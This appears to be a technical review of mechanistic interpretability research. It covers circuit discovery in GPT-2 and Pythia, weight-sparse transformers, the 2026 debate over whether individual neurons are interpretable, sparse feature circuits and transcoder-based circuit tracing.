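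Three heads near the end of the model had large positive effects. They attended mainly to "Mary", and their OV matrices copied names in general. Over 95% of the time, the input name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens, compared with under 20% for an average head. The team called these heads name movers, then looked for the heads that controlled their attention, and eventually identified 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they divided into seven classes.

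| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Copies information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | At the second "John", attends to the first and records its position |
| Induction | Does the same job by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | At the end of the sentence, reads this record and steers the name movers away from "John" |
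| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Attends to names and makes them less likely |
| Backup name mover | Takes over if someone removes the name movers |

Further interventions showed what information passed between the heads. When the researchers altered the recorded position of the first "John", the logit difference dropped almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they altered the name but kept the position, the logit difference hardly changed. The duplicate-token and induction heads were therefore passing on where the name had occurred, not which name it was. Experiments like this can label the nodes in such a graph, which start out unlabelled.

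Wang and colleagues then checked the circuit in three ways. To measure *faithfulness*, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with unrelated names. The circuit's 26 heads preserved 87% of the logit difference. The team left all the MLPs running, so this result does not show that the heads can do the task alone. When they removed every MLP after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

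A circuit is *complete* if it includes everything the model uses. If a model has two mechanisms that can each do the whole job, a circuit with only one of them is faithful but incomplete. To find such omissions, the team removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The scores stayed close when the team removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads. But when the team searched for the most damaging sets, it found some that left a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's original score.

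*Minimality* means that every head is needed. For each head, the team found a situation in which removing it changed the score by at least 1% of the original.

A simpler circuit shows why the first check isn't enough. It left out the backup and negative name movers, among others, yet its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the complete circuit's score differed by 0.46. Removing random sets of heads revealed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. Later work has found more reasons to distrust faithfulness scores, including cases where several circuits fit the same behaviour.

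The backup heads are a problem for ablation in general. When the researchers removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because heads that did not normally do this job took over. An experimenter who saw only that result might have concluded that the name movers were unimportant.

The circuit helped predict a failure. Since the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, a second mention of the correct name, "Mary", should lead to more errors. When the team added a sentence about Mary, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

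### Automating the search

Finding this circuit took a great deal of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for edges with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher supplies a graph of the model, prompts that elicit the behaviour, corrupted versions that don't, and a threshold τ. The algorithm then does the following:

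1. It starts with the full graph and goes to the output node.
2. It takes one incoming edge and replaces what that edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. It measures how far the predictions have moved from the original model's, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
4. If removing the edge has increased the divergence by less than τ, it discards the edge permanently. Otherwise it puts the edge back.
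5. It repeats this for every edge into that node, then moves to the next node back, until it reaches the input.

In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the graph's 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in the known circuit.

The method is sensitive to its settings, though. On two small transformers built to run a known program, it recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros but did poorly when it used values from corrupted prompts. In the indirect object task, it missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very low. Conmy and colleagues warn that the human-made circuits they judged it against probably contain mistakes.

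Redundancy causes trouble here too. Suppose two edges carry the same information and either is enough. ACDC tests one, finds that removing it does no harm, and discards it. The other edge is now essential, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had tested them in the opposite order, it would have kept the first edge instead. Conmy and colleagues report that the order changed the result in one of their experiments.

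The indirect object circuit remains a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task partly because researchers can compare their findings with the known circuit. But the circuit is so well known that it may be a poor test of whether an AI system can discover circuits itself. In a response printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes several of the main classes of attention head and cites previous work on them, though it wrongly credits the original research to Anthropic.

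### The same algorithm in different heads

A circuit would be less interesting if it existed in only one model at one point in training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia, a family of openly available models with copies saved throughout training. For each of four simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. Testing every edge by ablation would have been too slow, so they estimated each edge's importance from gradients.

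Individual heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one after about 30 billion. The model still did the indirect object task as well as before because other heads took over that function.

The algorithm itself hardly changed. The researchers measured how much each of its main steps mattered, from detecting the repeated name to copying the right one. Once the circuit had formed, these measurements stayed fairly steady until training ended at 300 billion tokens. The researchers also found much the same algorithm in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, with some differences. For example, the smallest model had no duplicate-token heads, and larger models tended to have larger circuits.

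This is encouraging for learning about large models from small ones, but it complicates the claim that the architecture supplies the right nodes, because the roles persisted while the heads that filled them changed. The evidence also comes from one family of models and from tasks simple enough for small models to do. Tigges and colleagues think more complex tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, may well give different results.

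### Heads with several jobs and rules that compete

Attention heads, like neurons, can have several meanings. Researchers first described induction heads as copying the next word of a repeated sequence, but in the indirect object circuit their output carries a name's position to other heads. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, so a label based on them describes what a head does on those sentences. Tigges and colleagues point out that nobody has established what name movers do across ordinary text. Some attention computations may also be spread over several heads, in which case no single head is the right node.

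Softmax also makes the edges hard to read. A token's attention weights add up to 1, so attending more to one word means attending less to others. Suppose an earlier word has a score of 2 and the only alternative, a marker at the start of the text, has a score of 0. The word gets 88% of the attention. If the text also contains a word with a score of 5, the first word's share falls to 5%, although nothing in its own row of either table has changed.

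This led to a dispute over skip-trigrams. Elhage and colleagues wrote that one could simply read them off the combined QK and OV matrices, though they noted that attention depends on all the earlier tokens. Their claim is false if it means that the model amounts to a list of independent rules. A counterexample uses texts in which the first word is A or B and the second is C or D, where the right answer is "yes" for AC and BD, and "no" for AD and BC. Independent rules would give each word a fixed number of points towards "yes", and the answer would be "yes" if the total were positive and "no" if it were negative. AC and BD together contain the same four words as AD and BC, so the two pairs must have the same combined total. But that total would have to be positive for the first pair and negative for the second, so no set of points gives all four right answers.

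Two heads in a single layer can solve this task. If B is present, the first head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the second word and writes "yes" for C and "no" for D. If A is present, the second head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the second word and writes "no" for C and "yes" for D. The first head's table contains a rule that C favours "yes", but that rule has no effect when B is present.

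Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, makes the same point about what one layer can represent, but with a weaker example. He trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the indirect object task, in which two names appear, one is repeated, and the model must give the other. A model with one layer and two heads solved it perfectly, and Adhikari argues that no set of skip-trigrams could do so. That is true only if the rules ignore position. A rule that gives a name one point for appearing in either of the first two positions, and subtracts one for appearing in the third, always picks the right name. The model's two heads do something similar, since one promotes both names and the other favours the correct name over the repeated one.

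The scores in the tables are correct, but the rules compete for attention, so nobody can tell what an entry does in practice without knowing which other words are likely to be present. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the attention weights at their values for one text, as Elhage and colleagues suggest, but what they learn then applies only to that text.

### Training a network to have a readable graph

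If a network's parts have too many jobs and too many connections, researchers can instead train a network whose parts have fewer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. They began with ordinary dense matrices and reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They also limited nonzero activations, but much less severely, to about one in four.

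A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many of them. The limit also gives the stream a privileged basis, since rotating the stream would generally fill the weight matrices with nonzero values.

The nodes in these circuits are much smaller than attention heads. Each is a single neuron, channel inside a head, or coordinate of the residual stream where a layer reads or writes. Each edge is a single nonzero weight.

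The team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of accuracy. They gave every node an on-off switch, froze nodes that were off at their average value over the training data, and trained the switches to minimise both the errors on the task and the number of nodes left on. They then checked that the circuit could do the task with everything else frozen, and that the full model did much worse when they removed only the circuit.

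The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two stages. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output in its QK circuit to find the opening mark, and the second neuron's output in its OV circuit to copy whether the mark was double or single. A positive value makes the model close the string with a double mark, and a negative value makes it use a single one. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges, including the 9 in the circuit, so even these parts are not completely separate from the rest of the network.

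Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. A head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The researchers realised that this method should fail on long lists, because each bracket's share of the attention shrinks as the text grows. The full model failed in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. That is stronger evidence than an ablation score, because the circuit let the researchers predict behaviour on inputs they had not used to find it.

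Circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many edges, on average, as equally accurate circuits in dense models that predicted code just as well. With the number of parameters fixed, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and the team thinks they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

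On harder tasks, the circuits still spread concepts over several nodes that also did other things. The researchers acknowledge that freezing nodes at their average value is a weaker test than replacing them with values they take on other inputs, and that their circuits don't fully pass the stricter test.

The experiment shows that training can produce a network with a readable graph, but not that ordinary networks contain one. The sixteenfold difference suggests that much of the tidiness came from the training. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment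 on a second task had a weaker effect. The dense model evidently holds information about the quotation mark that researchers can find and change through the bridge, but it may process that information through quite different connections.

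## The case for single neurons as the units

Gao and colleagues had to train special networks to get small circuits whose nodes included single neurons. If researchers could interpret the neurons of ordinary networks, they wouldn't need to train special ones or use a dictionary. Most researchers gave up on interpreting single neurons after 2020 because so many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2026 several groups returned to the idea, with evidence from much larger models.

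### Neurons compared with dictionaries

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits made of neurons need more nodes than circuits made of autoencoder features. The team gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences in which the next verb has to agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. The two sentences in a pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural.

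Each circuit was tested in two ways. Freezing every node outside the circuit at its average value should leave the model's preference for the right verb intact, and freezing only the circuit's own nodes should destroy that preference. The best kind of node is the one that gives the smallest circuit that passes both tests.

One reason neurons did badly in earlier comparisons was that researchers measured the MLP's output rather than its hidden layer. The output comes after the last matrix has mapped the neurons' activations back into the residual stream, where the coordinates are not special. When Arora and colleagues used the hidden layer, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

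The other reason was the method for ranking nodes. The usual method, integrated gradients, gradually moves a node's activation from its value on one sentence to its value on the other and averages its influence on the output along the way. This is slow and can be noisy in deep models. The team instead used RelP, which makes the network linear by freezing parts of its nonlinear operations at their values for the current sentence. For example, the SiLU function multiplies a number x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. Its curve is flat at about x = −1.28, so the ordinary gradient there is about zero, as if x had no influence, even though the output is −0.28. RelP freezes the factor at 0.22, so it attributes the whole output to x.

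With both changes, about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, and neurons did as well as autoencoder features in circuits of the same size. The autoencoders were ready-made, so better ones might still outperform neurons. The edges were less sparse than the nodes. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the team needed about 100,000 edges to preserve just over 80% of the preference.

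Arora and colleagues also looked at what the neurons meant, since a small circuit can still be hard to interpret. They asked a version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question that Anthropic researchers had earlier studied with learned features in a different model. The tracing found 257 neurons. The team picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These matched the groups in Anthropic's study. Amplifying, suppressing or reversing a group changed the model's top answer in five of the six cases. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. A single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions.

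The labels are approximate, though. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron is "words ending in 'un'". The other 234 neurons do not belong to any group. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### The car among the dogs

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that networks mostly don't pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and co-wrote *Zoom In*, the essay that did much to convince the field that they do. He calls the new essay a working hypothesis.

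*Zoom In* introduced superposition with a circuit from the image classifier InceptionV1. One neuron detected cars, and its strongest connections to the next layer went to several neurons that seemed to detect dogs. Cammarata and his co-authors concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later layers could recover it.

He now thinks this was a mistake. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone) summarises the new analysis in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. Researchers had labelled the neurons partly with *feature visualisation*, which adjusts an image step by step until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training images contained far more dogs than cars, so this tended to produce a picture of a dog. Cammarata's team traced the circuit, removed parts of it, and concluded that the neurons detect whether an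 object is symmetrical and facing the camera. Both a dog and a car seen from the front fit this description. Later circuits for cars and for dogs both use this signal, but Cammarata found nothing that recovers the car from the combination. He never saw another circuit with this structure and knows of no published one.

If no later neuron decodes the combination, then it doesn't store the car feature, and the field's original example of superposition doesn't hold. But the theoretical argument for superposition never depended on that example.

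Cammarata also reinterprets the neuron for cat faces and the fronts of cars as a detector of V shapes, according to Leiphone. Foxes' faces, flames and the jets of a fireboat activate it, and round things such as balls and wheels suppress it. The flames are some evidence for this, because nobody would expect a neuron for cats and cars to respond to them. But it is easy to find a label that fits images you have already seen, especially one as broad as "V shape", so the label needs to be tested on new images chosen to prove it wrong.

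### Retraining the image classifier

Researchers could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. Cammarata blames the network's architecture, along with weak tools. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, adding later design improvements meant to help deep layers learn, and now finds 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars.

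In a harsher test, which Leiphone describes, he cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so information could not bypass the layer. Each of the ten neurons had a broad but coherent meaning. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. If a shortage of neurons makes a network pack unrelated features together, each of these neurons should have responded to a mix of unrelated features.

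This is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, superposition helps only when features are rare, and a network without room for all its features does better to drop some of the common ones. Curves are probably among the most common features in photographs. A layer full of rare features, such as particular breeds of dog, would be a better place to run the same test.

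Other evidence from the same network counts against single neurons. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's early layers and found curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons and that filled gaps in the known set. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. But Cammarata reports that the autoencoder features he examined responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. Both findings may be right, since an autoencoder can find a useful direction that no single neuron represents even if its features respond more broadly on average.

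### Neurons that branch out

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron detects something narrow early in training and then spreads step by step to related things. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In an example from vision, a neuron starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, spreads to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in flower fields, and eventually reaches broccoli. The mixture would seem arbitrary to anyone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli.

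Under superposition, a neuron's meanings share it because they rarely occur together and so don't interfere, whereas under recursive generalization each meaning grew out of another. Researchers can check which happened by saving copies of a model during training. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret, he saw them begin responding to things plausibly related to what they already responded to. A chain of meanings reconstructed after training is much weaker evidence, because with enough links one can connect almost any two things.

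Even if every step makes sense, the resulting neuron still responds to both flowers and broccoli. Its outgoing weights apply to both, so an edge from it in the graph is ambiguous until someone works out which one the neuron is responding to.

### Ninety per cent of poles

Neurons in most current language models compute two weighted sums of the residual stream, a *gate* and an *up* value, and output SiLU(gate) × up. With a gate of 4, an up value of 3 gives an output of 11.8, and an up value of −3 gives −11.8. With a gate of −4, the neuron is nearly off, and an up value of 3 gives only −0.2. So when the gate is open, the neuron can push the stream along its write vector or in the opposite direction. These two directions are the neuron's *poles*, the subject of Cammarata's best-known figure, and they can have different meanings.

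Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. In 2023, by contrast, Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron of their one-layer model an interpretability score of 0 out of 14. That year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

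The models, the tools and the standard all changed between these figures, so they don't show that neurons went from 2% to 90% interpretable. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, had counted weak activations as well as strong ones. Cammarata says his estimate depends heavily on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. His Titanic neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He treats these responses as extensions of one function, but a stricter judge could count three functions. Other apparent second functions came from a tool that looked only at the preceding text, and so missed that the Titanic neuron often fires just before the word "boat".

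For strong activations in the sets he examined more closely, Cammarata puts the share that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%, but these samples were fairly small. He included a number because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he describes the number as a rough guide.

The essay attracted more attention than interpretability research usually does. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was among those who praised it, and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". Altman wasn't impartial, since OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*.

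*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises less enthusiastic comments that other researchers made to MIT Technology Review and elsewhere. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the overall picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

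### Measurements on a mixture-of-experts model

In November, Goodfire published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Cammarata. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) model. Each MLP layer in an MoE model consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a *router* selects a few of them for each token.

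They first addressed the complaint about weak activations. For every token, they kept the most active neurons in the chosen experts, 320 out of 4,096 in each layer, and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, the typical probability of the right token would have fallen from 13.5% to 12.8%. Removing nearly all the weak activations therefore does little harm on average, which gives the team a reason to neglect them other than their untidiness. The neurons kept differ from token to token, so the experiment does not show that the model could do without 92% of its neurons. An average over ordinary text could also hide more serious damage to rare skills.

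The team then judged what a neuron means by its role in the computation, rather than by whether the texts that activate it look alike. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations into *modes*, or distinct roles. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. For instance, one neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The team acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

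AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. The team tested these descriptions in three ways.

In the detection test, a second model read a description of a neuron and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the other passages were random text. Guessing would be right half the time if the two kinds of passage were equally common. But even a vague description can do well on this test. If a neuron fires on passages about Colorado, the description "places in the American West" would separate those passages from random ones quite well, and would fail only if the other passages were about somewhere similar, such as Utah. The result shows that the descriptions have the right subject, but it is much weaker evidence that they are precise.

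Simulation is a harder test than detection. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions, and the team measured how much of this damage they could undo by giving the model values predicted from the description, token by token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. They scored 73%, measured against a ceiling on how much damage could be undone rather than against all the damage. For example, if removing a neuron adds 0.010 to the loss and the ceiling is 0.008, a score of 73% means that the simulated values undo about 0.006. This is better evidence than detection because the description has to get the strength and timing right, and the score depends on the model's own predictions.

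In the last test, the description had to help a model write text that activates the neuron. Some of this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. That is good evidence about the strongest activations, and Tigges and colleagues claim little beyond those. They say that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that their descriptions are most precise there.

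### How many neurons a token needs

The figure of 92.2% comes from a single model. A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tried the same kind of test on 23 open models. They allowed each model's loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons it had to keep for each token. In Gemma 3, a family of models without experts, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number that each token needed went up:

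| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

How readable a graph is depends more on the number of neurons in it than on their share of the model's total. Arora and colleagues needed only 200 neurons because they were explaining one narrow preference between two verb forms. A graph that explained everything a large model does with a single token would have hundreds of thousands of nodes, and would be hard to read even if each node were clear.

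The group also found that Goodfire's figure depends on which neurons are counted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a *shared expert* that processes every token, and Goodfire left it untouched. When the shared expert's neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

The router may also make neurons look more selective by sending similar tokens to the same expert, so that the tokens reaching its neurons vary little. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

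### What counts as one thing

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have one simple effect on the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron makes the word "John" more likely both when the text concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatically generated description doesn't mention this effect.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, use this example to argue that earlier researchers often looked at the wrong end of the neuron. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. They also found that a given output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were more spread out, and they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, though most of those neurons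 represented something related to it. They wrote the paper as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, where another team was still treating neurons as polysemantic in August 2026.

This answers part of the objection to polysemantic neurons, but whether a neuron counts as "one thing" then depends on whether one looks at its effects or its causes. A researcher can treat the John neuron as a single node when predicting the model's next output, but explaining why it fired requires looking earlier in the network, because the neuron alone doesn't distinguish the hacker's tool from the saint.

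The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a forum user called testingthewaters praises Goodfire's work but points out that the field began partly to anticipate harmful behaviour nobody had yet seen. Descriptions that predict neurons well on ordinary text may fail on the strange inputs that produce such behaviour.

Giving every neuron exactly one meaning would not eliminate superposition either, because superposition and neuron polysemanticity are distinct, as the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. A transformer typically has four neurons per layer for each dimension of the residual stream, and dozens of layers write to the same stream. The neurons' write vectors therefore cannot all be perpendicular, so a neuron that reads one of them would also pick up traces of others. Some edges in the graph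 would still be interference, even if every node had a clear label.

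## Graphs whose nodes are features

A dictionary of features doesn't show how they are connected, and each head or neuron in an ordinary circuit may serve several functions. Many researchers therefore combine the two descriptions into one graph, in which features supply the nodes and circuits supply the edges. Olah and colleagues could read the edges from the weights because most of their features were single neurons. Researchers who use learned features first have to build the dictionary into the network's graph.

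### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this with Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers. They trained a separate autoencoder for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. Each autoencoder splits the activation vector x at its location into

x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + ε

Here the v's are feature directions, the f's are their strengths, b is a constant vector, and ε is the error, the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The errors made up 1 to 15% of the variance. Since the right-hand side includes the error, it equals x exactly, so the researchers can substitute it for x without changing the model's output. Each feature strength and each error is then a node they can change separately.

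Next they look for the nodes that matter to a behaviour. Take the sentence openings "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measure the model's preference as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The direct way to test a feature is to run the model on the first opening, set the feature to the strength it has on the second, and see how much the preference changes. With so many features this would take too many runs, so the team estimated the change as

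(change in preference per unit of the feature) × (strength on the second opening − strength on the first)

If a feature for plural subjects has strength 0 on "The teacher" and 2 on "The teachers", and the preference rises by 0.3 per unit, the estimated effect is 0.6. A single backward pass through the model gives this rate for every node at once. The estimate treats the rate as constant, which works badly for some nodes in the early layers. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, with ten steps between the two strengths.

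They kept the nodes whose effects exceeded a threshold. To estimate an edge's strength, they multiplied the upstream node's effect on the downstream node by the downstream node's effect on the preference. They subtracted any influence that travelled through a third node, then removed the edges that fell below a second threshold.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" measured a circuit's faithfulness by freezing every node outside the circuit at that node's average value. A score of 1 means the circuit preserves the model's whole preference for the right verb, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every node frozen. Circuits of fewer than 100 feature nodes preserved most of the preference, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to preserve half.

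This comparison makes the features look better than they are. Each error node counts as one node although it holds a whole vector, and performance collapsed when the team removed the residual stream's errors. Also, the "neurons" were coordinates of the residual stream and of the layers' outputs. Arora and colleagues later found that using MLP outputs makes neuron circuits far larger than necessary.

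The features were easier to interpret, though. Human raters gave random features an average of 53 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 33 for random neurons. Features in one of the verb circuits scored 62. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, who may be better at this than most people.

The team hand-labelled a circuit for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the clause about the managers, and attention moves the information about the subject to the clause's last word. The circuit for "The secretaries near the cars" shares over 85% of its features with this one, so the model seems to handle the two constructions similarly. However, the team set a high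 threshold to keep the graph small enough to label, and the resulting 86 nodes had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the labelled circuit leaves out most of what the model does.

Marks and colleagues also automated the search for circuits. They grouped pieces of text by the model's internal activity and found circuits for thousands of groups. In one group, the next word was always "to". The circuit for this apparently single behaviour had two mechanisms, one for phrases like "excited to" and another for phrases like "asked us to". The team also edited a circuit to stop a biased classifier from using gender.

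### Replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder

The edges of a sparse feature circuit describe how features affect each other on the sentences researchers used to find it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, wanted connections that hold for every input. MLP layers make this difficult because a feature before an MLP affects a feature after it through many nonlinear neurons, so the strength of the connection varies with the input. An experiment on one text might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames also activate it or whether the Polish feature sometimes fails to.

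Their solution was to replace the layer with a transcoder. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but where an autoencoder tries to return the vector it received, a transcoder receives the MLP's input h and tries to return the MLP's output. Training minimises the average of

‖MLP(h) − b − f₁(h)d₁ − f₂(h)d₂ − …‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(h)

Each feature now has a vector eᵢ that reads from the stream before the MLP and a vector dᵢ that writes to the stream after it. These are the two vectors that a virtual weight requires. The direct contribution of feature i to the input of a later feature j, on the same token, is

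fᵢ(h) × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The earlier feature's strength depends on the text, but the dot product doesn't. If the dot product is 0.5 and the earlier feature has strength 3, the earlier feature adds 1.5 to the later feature's input. On a text where the earlier feature is inactive, it adds nothing, but the researcher can still see the connection of 0.5.

The same multiplication shows how strongly each token in the vocabulary would activate a feature. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues could therefore guess, without looking at any text that activated the feature, that it responds to Polish and similar surnames.

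Transcoders would be less useful if their features were harder to interpret than those of autoencoders. The researchers examined 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an autoencoder without knowing which was which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable. The samples are too small to show that transcoder features are more interpretable, but there is no sign that they are less so.

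### Circuit tracing

Ameisen and colleagues extended the idea with a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the output of the MLP there and in every later layer. The imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all the layers up to that point:

ŷ_ℓ = W_(1→ℓ) a₁ + W_(2→ℓ) a₂ + … + W_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

where a_k lists the feature strengths at layer k, and W_(k→ℓ) holds the directions that those features write at layer ℓ.

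Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders that each cover a single layer give a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder reduces this path to features in the first layer that write to all the other layers.

The largest cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token. Its reconstruction error was about 22%. These errors accumulate when the transcoder replaces every MLP, so the team builds a separate *local replacement model* for each prompt. In this model, the errors are added back at every layer and token, and the attention patterns and normalisation factors are frozen.

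Freezing the attention patterns and normalisation factors makes the remaining influences linear. With a head's attention weights fixed, doubling a feature's contribution to one token's stream doubles what the head passes on from that contribution. Normalisation divides the stream by a number that depends on the stream, so fixing that number makes this step linear too. The transcoder replaces the MLPs, so the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold.

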